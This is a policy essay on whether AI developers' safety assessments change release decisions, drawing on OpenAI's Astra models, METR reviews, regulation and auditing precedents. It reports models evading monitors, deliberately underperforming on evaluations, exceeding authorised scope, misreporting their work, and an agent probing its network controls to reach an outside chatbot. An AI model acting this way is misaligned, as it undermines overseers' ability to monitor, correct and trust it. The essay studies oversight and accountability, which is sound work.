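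It is harder to say how long Astra was delayed. It launched 27 days after OpenAI's first notice, but the company had not announced a release date to measure against. Axios reported on 10 August that OpenAI would eventually release the model. If so, the remaining tests could more easily affect when and on what terms Astra came out than whether it did. Abandoning Astra would also have been very expensive, because it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios.

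One bad result did not delay Astra's launch, because OpenAI treated it as a research problem that it could keep working on after the release. Astra could evade monitors on some sabotage tasks, and could also go undetected when it deliberately underperformed in evaluations. This matters for any assessment, since a model that can hide an ability can make a test for it look reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by also examining the model's internal activity.

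OpenAI also changed its account of the evidence six days after the release. On 9 September, it revised the system card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and how the test that tempted models to attack security systems related to that training. Astra had never attempted such an attack in that test, and OpenAI had cited this result on 1 September when it declared the safeguards sufficient. In the revised card, OpenAI gave a fuller warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

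Government pressure could also have encouraged caution, because a company that expects the government to review its models has a reason to look careful. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. That same week, officials had briefed selected companies on a planned process for evaluating models before release.

Restricting the best cybersecurity features also suited OpenAI's business. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue, and releasing such a product to a small group of trusted testers is a natural way to start selling it. OpenAI also expected to list on the stock market, where a serious accident could cost it more than a few weeks' delay would. But OpenAI said its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". These motives could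 explain a general show of caution, but they explain much less well why OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use just after the result came in.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was holding back its next flagship model, which was supposed to be better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

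News reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled an October launch. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited The New York Times for a similar account. But an Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), and Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) both described a delay.

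Both descriptions could be right. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the company's new frontier model. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI scrapped one version and customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI also published a system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the shared version number doesn't establish that Terra came from the withheld model.

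This is the clearest case in the table of an assessment informing a decision. OpenAI dropped a planned release after the model got worse in two identified ways. The company was also under other pressures, and holding back a model was good publicity at the time. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Altman was due to speak at the company's developer conference.

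The cancellation may also have done OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. The company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller GPT-6 models about three weeks later, so it already had new products to sell. Cancelling its first flagship after a long gap would have been a harder test of its willingness to stop a release.

But publicity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld this product in particular. On 29 September, the day after the announcement, OpenAI updated the Astra system card with safety information about Dots, its always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid launches that looked risky that week, it would have had at least as much reason to hold back Dots. The recent incidents probably made OpenAI stricter, and the test results determined which model fell short.

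It is still unclear what "the bar" was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

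*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the system card for OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and better at evading monitors in some tests. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra's lapses may have been much milder, and OpenAI had adjusted how it refuses high-risk requests after finding it easier to jailbreak. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September.

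### Two predictions

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to produce strong safety cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, and that the companies would go ahead without them. Holden Karnofsky did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any company slow down significantly on its own.

Greenblatt's prediction has held up well so far. OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, while it still regarded full safety cases as an aspiration and while one of the model's safeguards was getting weaker. A defender of OpenAI could say that Greenblatt was mainly worried about AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, which Astra does not yet do. OpenAI also offered substantial evidence of safety, though it fell short of a safety case.

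OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is not a clear counterexample. As far as the public knows, the model failed because it compared badly with its predecessor, which OpenAI was already selling. A company can apply that test without showing that the predecessor is safe. If each model only has to match the last, the risk can still rise as models become more capable and more people give them access to their accounts and files.

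Events have fitted Karnofsky's prediction less well. OpenAI slowed Astra before any rival did the same, and attributed its response to its Preparedness Framework. In his favour, the framework was not the only cause, the main training pauses lasted weeks, and Astra was on sale within a month of the first notice. Whether the slowdown was "significant" depends on how much time OpenAI lost, which it hasn't disclosed. The restriction on Mythos Preview doesn't contradict his prediction, because Anthropic's written thresholds did not require it. Companies have shown more restraint than these two predictions might have suggested, but often for reasons that their policies did not state.

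### Why the record gives no true rate

The table does not give a reliable estimate of how often assessments stop releases. The count is too small to rule out a rate considerably higher than one in 20, as the earlier calculation for 20 releases showed, and the rows are not a random sample of the companies' decisions.

The table also leaves out models that developers stopped or fixed before the public knew about them. If a version of Astra fails the alignment evaluation that OpenAI requires before internal use, engineers can retrain it, and outsiders will see only the version that passed. The table would show "none" for that assessment, even though such a fix could be the most valuable thing an assessment achieves.

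Publicity also distorts the count. The only cancellation in the table, that of GPT-6.1 Astra, became public because The Wall Street Journal broke the news. A company may keep quiet about a failed model because the failure is embarrassing or helps its rivals, while at other times it benefits from advertising its restraint. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

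A few hidden cases would change the result greatly. One known stop among 20 models is a rate of 5%. If the three companies had quietly stopped five more flagships over the same period, the true rate would be six out of 25, or 24%. With ten more, it would be 11 out of 30, or 37%.

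## Decision rules and records fixed before results are known

If OpenAI had published a decision rule before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, stating which results would lead to which decision, outsiders could have checked which standard the model failed to meet and whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same one.

Developers have accepted the general idea of setting rules in advance for years. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and timetables for testing among the elements companies' policies share. But these policies cover every model a company builds and leave the company a lot of discretion over any single release.

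### A procedure for one release

The people who will decide on release should write the rule while the model is still training. They should list their options, such as general release, release to selected organisations, or no release, and state which results lead to each. At least one plausible result has to stop the release. If nobody can name one, the test has no value for this decision, and the company should find a better test or admit that it has already decided. The rule also needs a default for missing or unclear results, because otherwise, if a test breaks, the decision-makers can do whatever they already wanted to do.

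Each decision-maker then privately writes down what result they expect and how likely they think release is, and gives the note to someone outside the project. An executive who puts the chance of release at 99% whatever the tests find is describing ratifying use. Executives could write lower numbers to look open-minded, but a long run of releases would eventually show that those numbers were too low. If they really had a 30% chance of stopping each model, they would release ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

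Next, staff lock the test plan, which covers the tests, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, the scoring, and acceptable grounds for excluding a result. They can file a hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text, with an outside auditor. Changing one word of the plan changes the code, so the auditor can later confirm that nobody edited it. Staff have to lock the plan before they try the tests on an unfinished version of the model, because otherwise they can write a rule they know the model will pass. The plan can be short, since early, simple analysis is often more useful than a polished document that arrives late.

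Testers also need a minimum amount of time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company wait a fixed number of days after filing a new model version's hash with an auditor before using that version internally for anything other than safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many agents, take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident. A minimum wait would keep a launch date from cutting testing short, but it would not require anyone to act on the results.

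During testing, staff log every run, including those they abandon. If they depart from the plan, they record why and whether they had already seen the result. Before launch, the decision-makers write down their decision, their reasons and what result would have changed it. Anyone who disagrees should add their objection in their own words, since caveats tend to disappear when someone else summarises them.

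This is what the record might look like for an invented model called Larch 2:

| Day | Entry | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision rule | The model gets five attempts at each of 40 unpublished hacking tasks. If it solves 8 or fewer, anyone can use it. If it solves 9 to 16, only selected organisations can. If it solves 17 or more, or if more than four tasks give no valid result, we withhold it. |
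| 1 | Expectations | Chief executive: 6 tasks solved, 85% chance of general release. Head of safety: 9 tasks solved, 45% chance. |
| 2 | Test plan | An auditor has the hash. Staff may repeat a task only if equipment fails. |
| 10 | Minimum time | Final version ready. Earliest possible decision is day 30. |
| 17 | Deviation | A server crashed during two tasks. Staff repeated both before seeing any scores. |
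| 26 | Result | The model solved 11 tasks. |
| 30 | Decision | Selected organisations only. A score of 8 or lower would have led to general release. |
| 30 | Dissent | Head of product: "Three of the solved tasks use flaws that software makers have since fixed. We should leave them out." |

The head of product's argument is reasonable, and accepting it would lower the model's score to 8 and let anyone use the model. But nobody would have looked for tasks to exclude if the model had scored 8 originally, and someone who searched equally hard for reasons why 11 was too low might have found some. The company therefore follows its rule and considers the objection when it plans the next test. Without the record, it might have published a score of 8 out of 37 with a sensible footnote about the excluded tasks, and readers could not have known that excluding them had changed the release decision.

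### What advance commitment did to scientific findings

Scientists use similar commitments in registered reports. Before anyone knows a study's results, a journal reviews its plan and agrees to publish it. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

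The first figure is too high to represent research fairly. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect to reach it. If half the hypotheses were true, and studies detected 80% of real effects and wrongly found an effect in 5% of the other cases, 42.5% of results would be positive, close to the figure for registered reports.

The comparison is still not a clean experiment, because researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for claims they doubt, such as earlier findings they want to replicate, and more of those claims would fail in any format. Scheel and colleagues therefore say only that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain the gap. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, paired registered reports with closely matched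 standard papers. This makes the comparison fairer but cannot fully account for researchers' reasons for choosing each format.

Medicine has a similar example. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Before publishing, researchers had registered all of the later trials and their main outcomes in a public database, but none of the earlier trials.

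Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes. Developers who run dozens of tests have the same opportunity, except that they usually hope a test finds nothing.

Much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in placebo use, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But they say they can't show that registration caused the change. In their table, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the database opened to the public, so registration could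 have constrained how researchers reported those trials but not how they first designed them.

Both studies measured what researchers reported but not how anyone acted on those reports, so a developer needs to set its decision rule in advance as well as its test plan.

### How American courts treat late reasons

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Court found that the precedents the agency had cited did not support its decision, and refused to consider the better arguments its lawyers offered later. The agency then made the same decision with a new explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

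Judges have also rejected assessments that came too late. In 1996, a federal agency agreed to help the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, seek an international quota to hunt grey whales. The agency finished its environmental assessment the next year and found no significant impact. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court ruled that the assessment was untimely and inadequate. The agency had to start the assessment again, but the tribe had already killed a whale in 1999.

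Seven months after the ruling, the National Marine Fisheries Service published a new draft, the *Draft Environmental Assessment on Issuing a Quota to the Makah Indian Tribe* (2001). Opponents sued again, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit found that substantial questions remained about the hunt and required a fuller study. Redoing an assessment is therefore not always a formality, but here it took a second lawsuit to make the agency look harder.

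In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a reason that an official gave when he made his decision but that looked invented. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But according to Justia's page on the case, Ross took steps to restore the question a week into his job, with no concern for voting rights, and his staff tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but sent the decision back because Ross's explanation did not match what had happened.

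Several justices thought this went too far. Justice Alito wrote that courts had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (WRAL, *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*). Justice Thomas noted that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual (Independent Women's Forum, *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question*, 2019). The majority left the government free to try again with a new reason (SCOTUSblog), but the government had told the justices that it had to finalise the census form within days. It gave up in July, and the deadline probably did as much as the ruling to keep the question off the census.

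Ross lost because his staff left dated evidence of what they were doing and because he relied on a single reason. He would probably have won if he had obtained the Justice Department's request first, kept his earlier plans out of writing and listed three respectable reasons. Judges normally read only the record that the agency puts together, and they order the agency to hand over more only when there are strong signs of bad faith. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes the majority's acknowledgment that agencies typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones.

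These doctrines restrain government agencies, not private developers, but they still suggest which documents outsiders should want from a developer. A rough note an executive wrote before the tests is better evidence than a polished explanation written afterwards. However, a company may tell staff to write less in its log if its lawyers expect a court to read it.

### What three sets of rules require before release

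California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

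The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act much closer to California's. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework, and to publish a report by the time they release each new model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

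The European Union's code of practice comes closest to making the assessment govern the decision. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026. Signatories define in advance what risk they consider acceptable and promise to proceed with a model only if its risks meet that standard. By the time of release, they give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes how they made it, and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim version on time. They don't have to publish the full report, but they must publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

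All three sets of rules rely heavily on what the company itself writes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. Under the Californian and New York laws, a company must stop a release after a bad assessment only if its framework requires it. Under the European code, a company must stop a release whenever the risk is unacceptable, but it sets the standard for acceptable risk and is the first to apply it. None of the three requires a developer to file its test plan with anyone before testing, so a regulator who receives a favourable report may not be able to tell whether the company changed the tests after it began.

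### OpenAI's blocking evaluation

OpenAI goes beyond these laws in one respect by running a blocking alignment evaluation before employees can use a model for ordinary work. Under the same controls, OpenAI also restricted Astra to limited internal use at first, then made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

OpenAI gave more detail in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's policy, some of the tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past work with OpenAI's coding tool to see how the new model would have behaved. Staff also check how easily they can monitor the model. Before the model can leave the isolated research environment, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

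This test is better timed than most assessments because a bad result can still prevent the first risky use. But in the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI gives no pass mark and does not say who could waive the requirement. Outsiders can therefore learn from the word "blocking" when the test happens, but not what result would block the model. OpenAI may soon move such checks even earlier, since it said in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

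OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing top-priority monitoring alerts is much easier to check because it is a specific number. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours after that. If the alert had top priority, staff took about five times as long as the limit allows. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, so it clearly took the incident seriously, but outsiders can see that the first response may have been slow only because OpenAI had published the time limit.

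### When the tests go out of date

The main objection to fixed rules is that models change faster than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise describes the limits of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

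Outdated tests can make a rule too strict or too lax. If every new model gets full marks on a test of hacking ability, a rule based on that test will stop all of them, including those with excellent safeguards, and executives will quickly notice. When the test measures good behaviour instead, full marks for every model mean that the rule stops nothing, and nobody has a commercial reason to complain. OpenAI dropped two older tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Astra scored 99.99% on another test of whether models obey the right instructions. A rule based on any of these tests would now stop almost no new models.

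A company can deal with much of this by also deciding in advance how it will replace a test. It could change tests only between models, and run the old and new versions side by side at least once. OpenAI did something similar after updating some of its alignment tests. It added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card and recorded the change in a dated public log. These additions came 19 days after Astra's release, too late to affect the release decision, but they give outsiders a baseline for later models.

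The rule also has to allow for dangers that no test covers. The simplest way is to let executives be stricter than the rule whenever they like, so that they can stop a model with perfect scores if it fails in an unexpected way. They will sometimes have good reasons to be more lenient, such as a broken test. But a company under pressure to launch will find such reasons easily, so someone who does not report to the people planning the launch should have to approve any decision to be more lenient.

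## Reviewers and overseers with power to object

The power of people outside the launch team to hold a company to its decision rule depends on what they can see, when they see it, who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish their findings, and whether they can delay the launch.

A reviewer who reads only the published assessment can find weak arguments in it, but can't see evidence the company omitted. A reviewer who sees all the evidence after the launch can improve only later decisions. Giving reviewers freedom to publish lets customers and regulators act on objections that executives ignore, but it doesn't delay a release.

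The choice of reviewer matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a company can choose from five reviewers, two of whom would object to a planned release. There is a 40% chance that a reviewer picked at random would object. But if the company knows their views, it can hire one of the other three and get a sincere endorsement.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

METR had good access when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave it an internal critique of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from the staff survey. METR needed those questions to discover how coarse the survey's answers were.

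METR's official review came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6. METR began the review on 6 March, 29 days after Anthropic released the model. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May. By then, selected organisations were already using the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's criticism could still improve the wording of the report and the design of the next survey.

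The delay also gave METR evidence from months of public use, which nobody could have had before the launch. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, METR said it would have been less confident without several uneventful weeks of public use. A reviewer working before release would often have to call the evidence inconclusive, and the decision would then depend on the company's rule for unclear results.

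Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted parts of it, but did neither. It had let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. This made the veto harder to use.

METR worked on almost the opposite terms in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could withdraw silently before agreeing to disclose its private information. A silent withdrawal can hide a bad result more easily than a veto, which everyone would notice.

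METR acknowledged feeling pressure in that pilot. Because it depends on good relationships with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but pressure can affect close calls like these without anyone acting dishonestly.

METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to step aside, and adds that METR has too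 few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is hard to dispute. The effect of the social ties is harder to assess, since METR has published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

### More access, less published evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that material was redacted and whether its absence affected the findings.

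Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was more serious than the one in May, when METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

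Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, because faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk the review was meant to assess.

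Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Investors can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants share detailed standards. But researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could partly address this by showing the same material to a second team working separately from METR.

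The table compares the terms of METR's work. METR had no power to delay a release in any of these cases. The third row covers a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to this review before the new terms.

| Work | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
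| Review of February report, May 2026 | Internal documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Pilot at four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Could redact or withdraw silently |
| Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | No veto, but redacted most of the key evidence |

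OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Review that Anthropic's Trust can demand

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a risk report, and must also approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Friendships and shared offices, which are among Gyges's concerns, don't disqualify anyone.

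Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic must give reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it, so even a prompt review can follow the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

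A full external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company can therefore avoid a compulsory review by concluding that the model has not crossed the threshold, which is the judgement an outsider would most want to check.

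Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. This is weak evidence of neglect, since METR later reviewed parts of the report anyway. The Trust's power to request a review will matter most when Anthropic would rather not have one. Even then, the Trust can ask for a private review, which would inform its members but nobody outside.

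Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice if it redacts too much from the public version of a report. Regular-clearance staff see a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 staff must receive the unredacted one. That is enough people to include some who disagree with the report, but the policy does not specify who chooses them. If managers picked mostly people who had worked on the report, the company would meet the requirement without learning much.

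### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on how auditors' incentives affect their honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to please the plant.

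The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

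Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

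The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or central payment without either. Paying the auditors properly and sending technicians to repeat their work also cost money. If the regulator stopped the back-checks, or auditors learned which plants would be back-checked, the system could lose much of its effect even if its rules stayed the same.

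Frontier developers could pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire evaluators and assign them to models. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, with the same tools and number of attempts. Repetition should work well for a fixed hacking test, whose score others can reproduce. It would be harder for judging whether a model might deceive its developer, because nobody has a test that gives the right answer.

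Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators, and there are few. New evaluators would need time to learn a company's systems, and more people would know its secrets. A developer could reduce these problems by keeping its usual evaluator and letting the independent body assign only the team that repeats the tests. The developer would still choose its main evaluator, but that evaluator would know that the second team might catch an error that favors the developer.

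Honest auditors mattered in Gujarat partly because a regulator could punish plants that exceeded a legal limit. If an AI developer could ignore an accurate report without penalty, better auditors would inform the public but might not change the developer's release decision.

### What companies promise, and who checks

Most developers make few written commitments to independent oversight. The December 2025 comparison *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from risk management in other industries. The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 75%, so competitors have already made many of the missing commitments.

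Seven companies scored 10% or less on giving someone the job of challenging management. OpenAI received one of the highest scores, 50%, for its Safety Advisory Group, but lost marks because its leadership can make decisions without the group. None of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but now refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead. The company had also said it would update its safety cases through further testing, and now says it may. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

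These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company could ignore a detailed framework or have excellent internal controls despite a vague one. The comparison also scored Anthropic's older policy, from before the Trust gained its new powers. Even so, when a framework no longer names the body responsible for a decision, outsiders can't ask whether that body met or what it concluded.

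Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need an internal audit function. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to the board, so managers can't filter their findings. Schuett thought they could identify weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and receive reports from whistleblowers. Seven of the 12 companies in the comparison, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit.

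The evidence for internal audit comes mostly from financial controls. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom found $3.8 billion in false accounting. The chief financial officer asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone the work. She went to the board's audit committee, and the company disclosed the fraud within weeks. The auditors succeeded partly because they could reach the board without going through the executive whose work they were examining. The case also shows that a company with internal auditors can still miss a huge fraud for some time.

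Auditors take up staff time and may slow down a launch, and developers would have to find people who understand both auditing and AI. Auditors could also end up checking only whether staff had completed each step. Anthropic's annual outside review of its policy is designed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its reviewers could confirm that Anthropic ran its staff survey and still not notice that the answers were too coarse to show a very low risk.

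### Assigned critics and real dissenters

A company can also appoint someone to argue against release. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, an internal Stress-Testing Team read the unredacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report also included a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's review included doubts about some of the evidence for alignment, since a developer who knows what it will measure may improve the measured result without improving alignment itself. Unlike an employee, Claude doesn't risk a career by objecting, but Anthropic trained it, and the report is about the risks from Claude models.

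In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups containing someone who really held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The real dissenters led their groups to produce more and better ideas. Devil's advocates could even prompt people to think of further reasons for what they already believed.

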